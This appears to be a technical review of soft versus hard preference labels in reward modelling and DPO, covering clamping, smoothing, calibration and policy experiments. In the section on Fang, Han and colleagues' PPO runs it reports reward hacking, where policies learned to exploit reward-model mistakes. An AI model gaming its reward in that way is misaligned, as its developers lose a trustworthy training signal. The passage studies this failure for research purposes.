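Clamping labels to 40–60 percent shrinks the reward scale. The target gap for a label of 0.6 is about 11 times smaller than for 0.99. Shrinking every gap by a factor of 11 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 11.

Anthropic's KL penalty was weak, but clamping could have made it modest rather than negligible relative to the gap. The penalty usually reached at most about 0.1, which is 2 percent of a gap of 4.60 but 24 percent of a gap of 0.41.

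Smaller gaps can also slow the policy's training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward's variance over the responses the policy is likely to write. Dividing all scores by 11 divides this variance by about 120, which raises the bound about fivefold. With the same number of training steps, the policy would stay closer to its starting model and might seem less extreme for that reason alone.

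The change in scale was probably smaller than a factor of 11, because a reward model has to give similar pairs similar reward gaps. Suppose reasoning produces a label of 0.99 for 80 percent of a group of similar pairs and 0.01 for the rest. The single gap that best fits the whole group is 1.35 without clamping and 0.24 with it, a factor of 5.6. Many training pipelines would also cancel a uniform change of scale. Razin and colleagues describe normalising rewards as common practice, and optimisers such as Adam adjust their step size to the size of recent gradients. If scale explains the whole benefit, a developer could get the same result by raising β or stopping training earlier.

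Clamping can reduce memorisation. With labels near 0 or 1, a reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between two responses' scores, perhaps by relying on superficial features. Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw this in Anthropic's human preference data. They trained ten reward models, averaged their score gaps for each pair, and trained new models on the 10 percent of pairs with the largest gaps. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while the loss on held-out data rose. Label smoothing kept the training loss from approaching zero and significantly improved performance. Labels produced after reasoning might cause the same problem, since they make every pair look like a clear case.

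Two facts count against this as the main explanation. First, Anthropic typically trained its reward models for a single epoch, or one pass over the data. *RLBFF* (2025) uses the same limit because Bradley–Terry reward models are known to overfit with more. A model has little chance to memorise individual pairs in one pass, though it could still learn a shortcut that recurs in thousands of them, such as preferring responses that express sympathy.

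Much weaker smoothing also seems to be enough. Wang, Gan and colleagues varied the smoothing parameter ε for a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 85.1 percent when ε was 0.1. At higher values, it fell on both RewardBench and data similar to the training set. By this measure, clamping to 10–90 percent should have worked better than clamping to 40–60 percent, but accuracy doesn't show how a policy trained on the scores will behave.

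Wang, Gan and colleagues also trained policies, and in one comparison, smoothing the reward model's labels with an ε of 0.1 raised the policy's win rate against a fixed baseline from 6.8 to 8.8 percent, as judged by GPT-4. They standardised the reward scores during training, so a difference in overall scale can't easily explain the gain. Smoothing can evidently help in some other way, at least at this strength and with this type of reward model, whose score comes from the probability of an option token.

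**Clamping weakened the harmlessness signal relative to the helpfulness signal.** Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both AI harmlessness labels and human helpfulness labels, but clamped only the AI labels. The human labels were hard, so each has a gradient of size 0.5 at a gap of 0. Multiplying each source's gradient size by its number of comparisons gives a rough estimate of its share of the initial training signal.

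| AI harmlessness labels | Signal from 182,831 AI labels | Signal from 135,296 human labels | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 89,600 | 67,600 | 57% |
| Clamped to 20–80 | 54,800 | 67,600 | 45% |
| Clamped to 40–60 | 18,300 | 67,600 | 21% |

The imbalance continues after the first step because the gaps for helpfulness can keep growing, while those for harmlessness stop near 0.41. In reinforcement learning, the policy can then earn more reward by becoming more helpful than by becoming more harmless.

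Early in Anthropic's previous project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. "More extreme responses" could well describe the same behaviour, and clamping would also have shifted the balance towards helpfulness.

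Crowdworkers rated the clamped policy less helpful and more harmless than the one trained without reasoning, which does not obviously fit the idea that clamping shifted the balance towards helpfulness. Reasoning may have offset the shift by making the harmlessness labels more accurate.

Scale and balance seem more likely to be the main causes. If either is the cause, tighter clamping should keep making responses less extreme. Calibration would explain the effect only if the verdicts were surprisingly inaccurate, and mild smoothing should be enough to prevent memorisation. But this inference is weak because it rests on two qualitative remarks about two ranges, and several causes may have acted together.

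### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The experiment would start from one fixed set of pairs, chains and human helpfulness labels, and train one reward model on clamped AI labels and another on unclamped ones. Researchers could test two of the explanations by altering the scores of the unclamped model:

- Divide all its scores by a constant, so that its average gap matches the clamped model's. If the resulting policy behaves like the clamped one, the benefit came from scale.
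- Divide only its scores on harmlessness prompts. If this works and dividing all the scores does not, the benefit came from balance. A further run could give the unclamped AI labels less weight in the reward model's loss, since balance also affects which features the model learns.

If neither change reproduces the effect, calibration and memorisation remain as possible explanations. To test calibration, the researchers would measure how often the feedback model agrees with people, then train reward models on labels of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the winner. If calibration explains the effect, the best label should be close to the measured agreement rate and should change when the researchers use a more accurate feedback model. If clamping helps by reducing memorisation, its advantage should shrink as the number of training pairs grows.

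Each policy would need several training runs. Human raters who don't know which policy wrote a response would have to judge how extreme it is. The experiment should compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model as well as after equal numbers of training steps, because otherwise a policy could look better only because it had learned less.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of clamping ranges on AI preference labels, perhaps in part because later work often leaves out the reward model. For example, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* describes a version of Constitutional AI for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that ends with DPO.

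The closest later use is by Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, who generate adversarial data for testing safety measures. They also use a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and call the method probability clamping, but they clamp the reward model's own predicted probability, and the labels stay hard. Their loss is

loss = −log(clamp(σ(d), 0.4, 0.6))

With this loss, the gradient is the same as for an ordinary hard label while the gap is between −0.41 and 0.41, so it starts at 0.5 instead of the 0.1 that a clamped label gives. Outside that range, the loss is constant and the gradient is zero. A clamped label would pull a gap of 3 back towards 0.41, but this loss does not. It also does not correct a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by more than 0.41. By this formula, gradients vanish outside the range, although Fang and colleagues argue that their method avoids vanishing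 gradients.

In a comparison of no clamping with ranges of 0.2–0.8, 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.6, the narrowest range did best. It raised the coherence of the policy's responses from 2.82 to 3.24 on a five-point scale, and their diversity score from 3.83 to 5.46. Bai and colleagues also reported that a narrower range worked better, but this result doesn't replicate theirs because the two methods share only a target range. The evidence is limited because the same Llama model ranked the training data and scored coherence, and the experiments used one model family.

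### How clamping compares with other remedies

Clamping is one of several ways to moderate extreme labels. These methods differ in how much of the feedback model's judgment they keep and in what the developer has to supply.

| Method | What the label keeps | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping to 40–60 | The winner, and differences between 0.4 and 0.6 | A chosen range | None |
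| Label smoothing | The winner, and all differences on a compressed scale | A chosen ε | None |
| Temperature scaling | The winner, and the order of labels by confidence | Some pairs with human labels | Collecting those labels |
| Averaging over chains | How often the chains disagree | Sampled reasoning | Several chains per pair |

Clamping and label smoothing give nearly the same result for labels close to 0 or 1 but differ for labels in between. Clamping leaves a label of 0.55 unchanged, while smoothing with an ε of 0.4 moves it to 0.51. Clamping soft labels produced without reasoning would preserve the target gaps for near-ties but give every clearer case the same gap of 0.41, discarding much of the information that makes those labels useful. Bai and colleagues report clamping only for labels produced with reasoning.

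Temperature scaling can pull labels as close to 0.50 as clamping does without merging them. Dividing the log-odds by 11.3 turns 0.99 into 0.60, 0.999 into 0.65 and 0.90 into 0.55. Unlike clamping, temperature scaling is also reversible. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) applies it in the opposite direction, with a temperature of 0.2, to simulate people with stronger opinions, which turns a label of 0.60 into 0.88. The differences that temperature scaling keeps may not be worth much when the feedback model reasons before labeling, though, because the gap between 0.99 and 0.999 may reflect only how firmly the model worded its conclusion.

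The main advantage of temperature scaling is that developers fit its strength to human judgments instead of guessing it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes for language-model judges. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses a similar method to rank language models, fitting one number that converts the difference between a judge's scores for two responses into a soft target. At one extreme of that number every target is 0.5, and at the other the targets become hard labels, so fitting it sets how soft the targets are.

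Adjusting a single temperature isn't always enough to calibrate labels. When Li combined verdicts from many judges, temperature scaling left a cross-entropy loss of 0.545 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.012 for Platt fitting, because the errors were not symmetrical. More flexible methods overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, as labels from single chains of thought also do.

Labels that take only two values are simple to calibrate. If the feedback model's verdicts agree with people on 74 of 100 test pairs, the calibrated labels are 0.74 and 0.26. The standard error is about 0.04, which is small enough to show that 0.99 is far too confident. It is too large to show whether 0.6 or 0.8 is the better choice, because the two are about equally good at an accuracy of 0.70, less than one standard error away. With 500 pairs, the standard error would fall to 0.02. A developer who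 already plans to clamp could therefore use a few hundred human comparisons to measure the range instead of guessing it.

Averaging over chains is the only method in the table that adds information about individual pairs. If the model prefers response (A) in seven of ten chains, the averaged label is about 0.70. A clamped label from one chain is 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which chain the model happened to write. Clamping brings the label's average closer to 0.5 and reduces its random variation by the same factor, so it doesn't make a single chain more informative. Li and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by training a judge to state a probability, but the training took 50,000 preference votes.

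Extra chains take a lot of compute and did not improve agreement with people in Lee and colleagues' tests, so a developer might first sample ten chains for a few hundred pairs. If the chains nearly always agree, averaging them will produce much the same two values as a single chain, and the developer can clamp those values or set them to the measured accuracy. If the chains often split, the developer can see which pairs the single-chain labels misrepresent.

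## Do soft labels give better policies through a reward model?

Bai and colleagues make the most direct claim, reporting that soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones when the feedback model did not reason first. They suspect that the soft labels did better simply because they were fairly well calibrated. The experiments that come closest to testing this claim use human votes instead of a feedback model's probabilities, or soften hard labels by a fixed rule.

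### What Constitutional AI compared

Bai and colleagues make this claim in the same list of qualitative impressions as their claim about clamping. Crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons between 24 snapshots of the paper's policies, but Bai and colleagues don't identify any of those policies as trained on hard AI labels. Readers therefore can't tell how large the difference was or who judged it.

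Calibration is a reasonable explanation, but two others fit equally well. One is the scale of the reward model's scores. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same hyperparameters, so larger score gaps from hard labels would have weakened the KL penalty relative to the reward, and the policy would probably have become over-trained sooner.

Clamping also affects the balance between the AI labels for harmlessness and the hard human labels for helpfulness. If the AI labels were all 0.67 or 0.33, they would supply about 31 percent of the initial training signal, compared with 57 percent if they were rounded to 1 or 0. A developer could correct either problem without soft labels, by raising β or by giving the AI labels less weight.

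### Soft labels can match human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained some reward models on soft AI labels and others on hard human labels. They then trained a policy against each reward model and asked people to rank the policies' responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the first policy named. The adjusted figures are estimates of what that percentage would be if both responses had been equally long.

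| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over starting model | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Human feedback over starting model | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

On a third task, raters marked each response to a provocative prompt as harmless or harmful. They judged 88 percent of responses harmless for the model trained with AI feedback, 76 percent for the model trained with human feedback and 64 percent for the starting model.

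These results show that soft AI labels work, but not that they beat hard ones, because Lee and colleagues report no policy trained on thresholded AI labels. The AI-feedback and human-feedback policies differ in both who supplied the labels and whether the labels were soft. Soft labels may have made up for a less accurate labeller, or thresholded AI labels might have done just as well.

The labels were also softer on some tasks than on others. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the feedback model reasoned before giving its verdict, so most probabilities were probably close to 0 or 1 until the researchers averaged over the two orders. For harmlessness, it gave its verdict immediately, so those labels were probably the softest. AI feedback beat human feedback on harmlessness and tied with it on the other two tasks. This is at best weak evidence that softer labels help, because the tasks differ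 in many other ways, including the quality of the human labels.

How the researchers chose the final policies may also matter. From each training run, they picked four checkpoints with high rewards, then selected one using a language model's judgments and their own reading. This is sensible, but it would hide any deterioration late in training, when the difference between soft and hard labels should be largest.

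### A more accurate reward model can give a worse policy

Comparing reward models on held-out pairs is much easier than training policies and hiring raters. Liu and colleagues made such a comparison and found that soft labels raised RewardBench accuracy by about five points over sampled labels. However, one of Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that such a gain may not carry over to the policy.

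They labelled the same summarisation data with two prompts. In one they asked only which summary was better, and in the other they gave detailed criteria and asked for reasoning first. They trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels.

| | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that agree with human choices | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model accuracy on held-out human choices | 77.9% | 74.2% |
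| Policy's win rate over the starting model | 63% | 67% |
| Policy's win rate over the other policy | 41% | 59% |

The reward model that predicted human choices more accurately produced the policy that people liked less. Adjusting for length narrows that policy's head-to-head loss to 45 against 55 percent. Similarly, reward models trained on human labels were 2 to 8 points more accurate than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, yet their policies were no better. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is how people rate a policy trained on it.

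This experiment also complicates the case for soft labels. The simple prompt involved no reasoning, so its labels were presumably softer. They produced a more accurate reward model, as the theory of soft targets predicts, but a worse policy. The detailed prompt also contained better instructions, and its labels agreed with people slightly more often, which could explain why it led to the better policy. With only two policies, the experiment can't separate these effects.

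### Soft and hard labels from the same votes

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) make a more controlled comparison in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They used four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. The soft label is the share of votes for a response, with a tie counting as half a vote for each side, and the hard label is the majority's choice. They dropped evenly split pairs, so thresholding the soft labels gives exactly the hard labels.

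The votes come from people in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and from ten reward models in PersonalLLM. PersonalLLM is therefore the closest of the four datasets to AI feedback, but none of them uses a single feedback model's probability as a soft label.

The table gives results on RewardBench for reward models built on the smallest and largest Llama models in the study.

| Reward model and training data | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Brier score, soft | Brier score, hard |
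|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy in four of the six comparisons and a better Brier score in five. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy never differed by more than a point. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

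The large exception is the 1B model trained on MultiPref, where soft labels gave lower accuracy than guessing. MultiPref's annotators are unusually divided. In another group's version of the dataset, the majority averaged only 63 percent of the votes. A label of 0.63 has an initial slope of 0.13, about a quarter of a hard label's, so a small model may not learn much from such labels in two epochs. Thresholding strengthens the signal, which can help a model that would otherwise underfit. With the 8B model, soft labels did better on the same data.

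Fang, Han and colleagues also gave the hard-label models some protection by keeping the checkpoint that did best on held-out data. Even so, the 1B model trained on PersonalLLM's hard labels had a cross-entropy loss of 1.28 on RewardBench, compared with 0.72 for soft labels and 0.69 for giving every response the same score. Like Liu and colleagues' reward models trained without ties, it ranked most pairs correctly but was far too confident about the pairs it got wrong.

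### What happened to the policies

Fang, Han and colleagues then used 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a 1B Llama policy in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes up to 64 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one, with no further training. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), the policy trains on the reward model's scores. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the responses to 500 held-out prompts in place of human raters.

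Soft and hard labels gave similar results with best-of-N. With PPO, the policy trained on hard labels quickly deteriorated. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

This contrast is expected if the reward models differ mainly in the size of their score gaps. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so stretching the scores doesn't change which one it picks. PPO's updates depend on the size of the gaps, and Fang, Han and colleagues confirm that hard labels produced larger ones.

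A developer choosing between the two reward models by RewardBench alone would have picked the 3B model trained on hard labels, which failed in policy training. On RewardBench, that model was more accurate than the soft-label model, at 75.9 against 71.7 percent, and had the better Brier score. On PPE-P, the soft-label model was ahead on both measures.

This is probably the best available evidence that soft labels can lead to better policies, but it doesn't show that their extra information was the cause. The training settings list a single KL coefficient of 0.02, so the larger score gaps from hard labels also made the KL penalty weaker relative to the reward. Dividing the hard-label model's scores by a constant, or tuning the coefficient for each reward model, might have removed this problem.

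Another reward model in the study, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score, also deteriorated in PPO. It too appears to have been trained on the vote shares, so soft labels are not sufficient to prevent reward hacking. Fang, Han and colleagues prove that multiplying all of this model's means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The preference data therefore don't fix the scale of its scores, just as thresholded labels don't fix the scale of an ordinary reward model's scores. An arbitrary scale may have contributed to both failures, although the researchers did not test this.

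Their own method fixes the scale by adding rough labels that record whether each response's quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. Policies trained with it stayed stable and scored highest. Some of that gain may come from the models that supplied the extra labels. One of them, a Skywork reward model, scores 93 percent on RewardBench by itself.

### Do soft labels identify the pairs that divide people?

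A soft label should lead the reward model to give two responses similar scores when the preference between them is divided and very different scores when it is clear. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) casts doubt on this. It found that the score gaps were similar for pairs on which annotators agreed and pairs on which they split, even for reward models trained on every annotator's label.

Individual votes average out to the vote share, so gaps on divided pairs should have been smaller. Perhaps the reward model can't predict from the text which pairs will divide people, and learns an average gap for both divided and clear pairs. If so, soft labels would still shrink the gaps overall, as Fang, Han and colleagues observed. But most of the benefit would come from the smaller reward scale, and a developer could get the same benefit by raising β.

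Even if a reward model learned every vote share, the policy would not reflect disagreement, because at the usual small values of β the best policy almost never produces the less popular response.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by training several reward models. Each model counts as a vote for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes for a response should match the share of people who prefer it. For example, if three of five equally weighted models score (A) higher, (A) gets 60 percent of the vote. A developer would then train a separate policy on each reward model and either pick a policy at random or let the user choose.

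The first reward model in the set learns from the vote shares, and each model added later learns from the difference between those shares and the current set's prediction. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error possible for a single reward model that votes for one response. For a pair with a 60–40 vote split, that lowest error is 0.16, the square of 0.4.

This result is limited evidence about soft labels because Halpern and colleagues did not train a hard-label model for comparison. Their benchmark is a theoretical minimum for a single model that always sides with the majority. A single Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60–40 split with a reward gap of 0.41, in which case its predicted probability has no error. They also did not train any policies. To show that their reward models had different preferences, they had each one rank 100 responses to each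 of 50 prompts.

Vote shares from a few people are also noisy. With four annotators, a true share of 0.6 produces an observed share with a standard deviation of 0.24. A feedback model's probability doesn't have this sampling noise, though it may be biased.

### Smoothing hard labels

Two other studies start with hard labels and soften some or all of them. In both, the softened labels made policy training steadier, but neither study used a labeller's own probability as the target.

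In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also used the average score gaps from their ten reward models to look for wrong labels in Anthropic's human preference data. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the reward models scored the response the human had rejected higher on average. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels on 16 percent of the 500 pairs with the most negative averages, compared with 96 percent of the 500 with the most positive.

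They tried four changes to the training of the reward model:

- reversing the labels that seemed to be wrong
- adding a margin to the loss, larger for stronger preferences
- reversing labels and adding the margin
- smoothing the labels of pairs with negative averages and adding the margin.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy's divergence from its starting model rose steadily with three of the four changes, but rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the original labels and with the margin alone. In GPT-4's evaluations, all four changes significantly improved responses to harmful prompts compared with ordinary reward modelling, with smaller gains on helpfulness prompts.

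The policies trained on reversed labels, which are still hard labels, were as stable as those trained on smoothed ones. The stability may therefore have come from removing the influence of wrong labels rather than from softness itself. Soft labels from AI feedback are useful partly because they limit the damage when a verdict is wrong, so they help less if a developer can find and correct the wrong verdicts.

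A margin uses information about preference strength without limiting the score gap. With a margin m and a score gap d in favour of the chosen response, the loss becomes −log σ(d − m). At a gap of 3, raising the margin from 0 to 2 changes the slope from −0.05 to −0.27, so a clear preference pushes the gap further apart. Near-ties get a small margin, but their gaps can still grow without limit. A soft label uses the same information to set a finite target gap for both clear preferences and near-ties.

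Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, let the reward model soften its own labels during training. After each epoch, every label moves towards the reward model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − w) · old label + w · prediction

The language-model experiments used w = 0.7. If a pair starts with a label of 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the next label is 0.72.

Their motivating example has three responses with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one with the third. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the third response has a 0.27 probability of winning that comparison. If it does, a reward model that fits the hard labels fully will give the third response an infinitely higher score than the first, and the policy will choose the wrong response. Smoothing prevents this by moving labels towards the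 reward model's predictions. These predictions change slowly for pairs that are rare in the data, so the label for such a pair moves towards a value that is still near 0.5.

For the language-model experiment, Zhu and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's preference pairs using the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the new labels, then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against each one. With ordinary training, the loss on held-out pairs began to rise after one or two epochs, and the policy's true reward fell after a few thousand steps of PPO. With smoothing, the loss kept falling and the true reward kept growing. They chose the reward model with the lowest validation loss for both methods, so smoothing was better than early stopping alone.

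This setup resembles AI feedback because a larger model supplied the labels. The 6-billion-parameter model's scores imply a probability for each pair, and training on those probabilities would have tested the main question directly. Instead, the researchers took their soft labels from the smaller reward model's own predictions, which contain no new information about the pairs. The gain therefore shows that hard labels can be harmful when a reward model fits them too closely, but not how much a labeller's probabilities would add.

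Iterative smoothing also depends on stopping at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a pair of responses, the procedure has only one resting point, where the label is 0.5 and the reward gap is zero. If training went on long enough, the reward model would score both responses equally.

### When hard labels should do as well

The mathematics and these experiments suggest several situations in which thresholding should cost little.

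**The probabilities are already close to 0 or 1.** This is common when the feedback model reasons before giving its label. At a score gap of 3, the slope of the loss is −0.04 for a label of 0.99 and −0.05 for a hard label. This difference would barely affect a reward model trained for one epoch, so rounding the labels to 0 or 1 should not matter. Other changes to them still can, as Bai and colleagues' report on clamping suggests.

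If the feedback model is badly calibrated, rounding its soft labels to hard ones can help or hurt. Suppose it reports 0.95 for verdicts that are right 70 percent of the time. Rounding worsens the Brier score from 0.27 to 0.30, and both are worse than the 0.25 from a constant 0.5. If it instead reports 0.55 for verdicts that are right 90 percent of the time, rounding improves the score from 0.21 to 0.10. In either case, a developer with some human labels would do better to recalibrate the probabilities than to round them.

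If a developer keeps only clear pairs by dropping every pair with a label between 0.1 and 0.9, a reward model learns much the same ranking from the remaining soft labels as from hard labels. The scale of the scores is then a greater concern, because the dropped near-ties would have kept the gaps between scores small. A reward model trained on hard labels might rank responses equally well, but policy training might need a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop.

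When a developer uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, as in best-of-N selection, soft labels could still help by improving that ranking, but more accurate gaps between the scores have no effect. Fang, Han and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels with this method.

Soft labels are most likely to help in the opposite conditions, when the feedback model answers without reasoning, its probabilities are roughly calibrated, many pairs are close, and the policy trains for a long time against the reward model's scores. The comparison in Constitutional AI met at least the first of these conditions, and probably the next two. The benefit it reports is therefore plausible, though the paper doesn't quantify it.

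## What changes when the policy is trained on the labels directly?

DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model in between, so soft and hard labels directly affect the probabilities the policy assigns to responses. The most detailed comparison of soft and hard labels from a single feedback model comes from this setting. Soft labels did worse than hard labels when the loss used the probability as a target, but better when it used the probability as a weight.

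### How the policy stands in for the reward model

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β), and solve it for the score:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the score gap:

d = β · [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

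Every policy therefore implies a score gap for every pair. If training has doubled the probability of response (A) and halved that of (B), the bracket is log 4, or 1.39, and at a β of 0.1 the gap is 0.14. DPO puts this gap into the usual loss, −log σ(d), and trains the policy on a fixed set of pairs with ordinary supervised learning, so the policy does not have to generate responses during training.

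β now converts changes in the policy into score. At a β of 0.1, reaching the target gap for a label of 0.95 means multiplying the odds of (A) over (B) by about 6 trillion. That is less drastic than it sounds, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. Spread evenly over two responses of 100 tokens each, it is a change of about 16 percent per token.

### Why hard labels have no stopping point

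With a hard label, widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the loss. When a separate reward model learns from the labels, the gap grows in that model's scores, and the developer can still restrain the policy afterwards. In DPO the gap measures how far the policy itself has moved, so the developer has no later stage in which to restrain it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses the protection that an underfitted reward model gives.

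*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for a simplified case. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability separately. Training on hard labels then drives the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's probability to infinity for any β above zero. A larger β can slow this growth but doesn't change the limit.

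The same proof shows that the loss barely constrains the chosen responses. A policy reaches the minimum if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen one any probability above zero, so it could put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset. Fisch and colleagues consider their assumptions fairly realistic, since most datasets have one label per pair and policies have billions of parameters. In practice, developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum.

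A soft label of 0.67 removes the first problem because its target gap is finite. The second problem remains, because the policy can have exactly the right odds between (A) and (B) while both become very rare.

### A target or a weight

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, uses the probability as a target. Its loss is the cross-entropy that reward models use for soft labels, with the policy's implied gap in place of the reward model's. Write ρ for σ(d), the policy's implied probability that (A) is better. The update raises (A) relative to (B) in proportion to

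p − ρ

With a soft label, the factor reaches zero when ρ equals p and turns negative when ρ exceeds p, as it does with a reward model, but with a hard label it never reaches zero.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the probability as a weight instead. In the DPO loss, they replace the likelihood of each response with a weighted geometric average of both:

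- π(A) becomes π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p)
- π(B) becomes π(A)^(1−p) · π(B)^p.

Taking logs, the difference between the two averages is (2p − 1) times the original difference. (The averages should also have normalising terms, which Furuta and colleagues treat as constant.) The loss becomes

loss = −log σ((2p − 1) · d)

Writing ρ′ for σ((2p − 1) · d) and differentiating with respect to d gives an update factor of

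(2p − 1)(1 − ρ′)

Furuta and colleagues call this geometric DPO. When the label is 0.5, the factor is zero and the pair has no effect on training. Conservative DPO would instead pull that pair's gap back to zero.

The table gives the update factors for a near-tie and a clear case as the gap grows.

| Score gap | Hard label | Target, p = 0.55 | Weight, p = 0.55 | Target, p = 0.95 | Weight, p = 0.95 |
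|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The two methods start with the same update, because p − 0.5 equals (2p − 1) / 2, but they differ as soon as the policy moves. At a gap of 1, the soft target strongly reduces the gap on a near-tie, while the weight still increases it slightly.

For any label above 0.5, geometric DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does with a hard label. At a gap of 3, it pushes the near-tie apart almost as strongly as a hard label does, and at larger gaps it pushes harder. Geometric DPO therefore changes which pairs dominate early training, but it sets no target for the gap between two responses.

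### Three policies from one set of probabilities

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. For the soft labels, they took the probabilities PaLM 2-L gave to the tokens "(1)" and "(2)" and averaged them over both orders of the responses. They rounded these averages to get the hard labels.

They first labelled the original pairs in three common datasets: Reddit TL;DR (summaries) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The labels for TL;DR and Helpful clustered at 0.95 to 1 and at 0.5 to 0.55, with little in between, while those for Harmless were more spread out. The prompts may explain the difference. The TL;DR and Helpful prompts ask for a rationale before the verdict, while the Harmless prompt asks for the verdict at once. Averaging near-certain verdicts over both orders of the two responses would produce the two clusters.

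To get more labels in the middle of the range, the researchers kept each dataset's preferred responses and paired them with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They also made a fourth dataset from Plasma Plan, which contains everyday goals such as seeing a movie, each with a human-written list of steps. They paired each human plan with one by PaLM 2-L, giving about 60,000 training pairs. Two smaller versions, Skewed and Stairs, contain fewer confident labels. Skewed leaves out every pair labeled 0.8 or higher.

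PaLM 2-L then compared each trained policy's responses with reference responses from GPT-4 and from PaLM 2-L itself. The table gives each policy's win rate in percent.

| Training data | Hard, vs GPT-4 | Target, vs GPT-4 | Weight, vs GPT-4 | Hard, vs PaLM 2-L | Target, vs PaLM 2-L | Weight, vs PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma Plan | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plasma Skewed | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
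| Plasma Stairs | 65.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |

Weights did best throughout. Targets did much worse than hard labels on the planning data but were within 3 points of them on the Anthropic and Reddit data. The ranking on Plasma Plan stayed the same when the researchers replaced PaLM 2-XS with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

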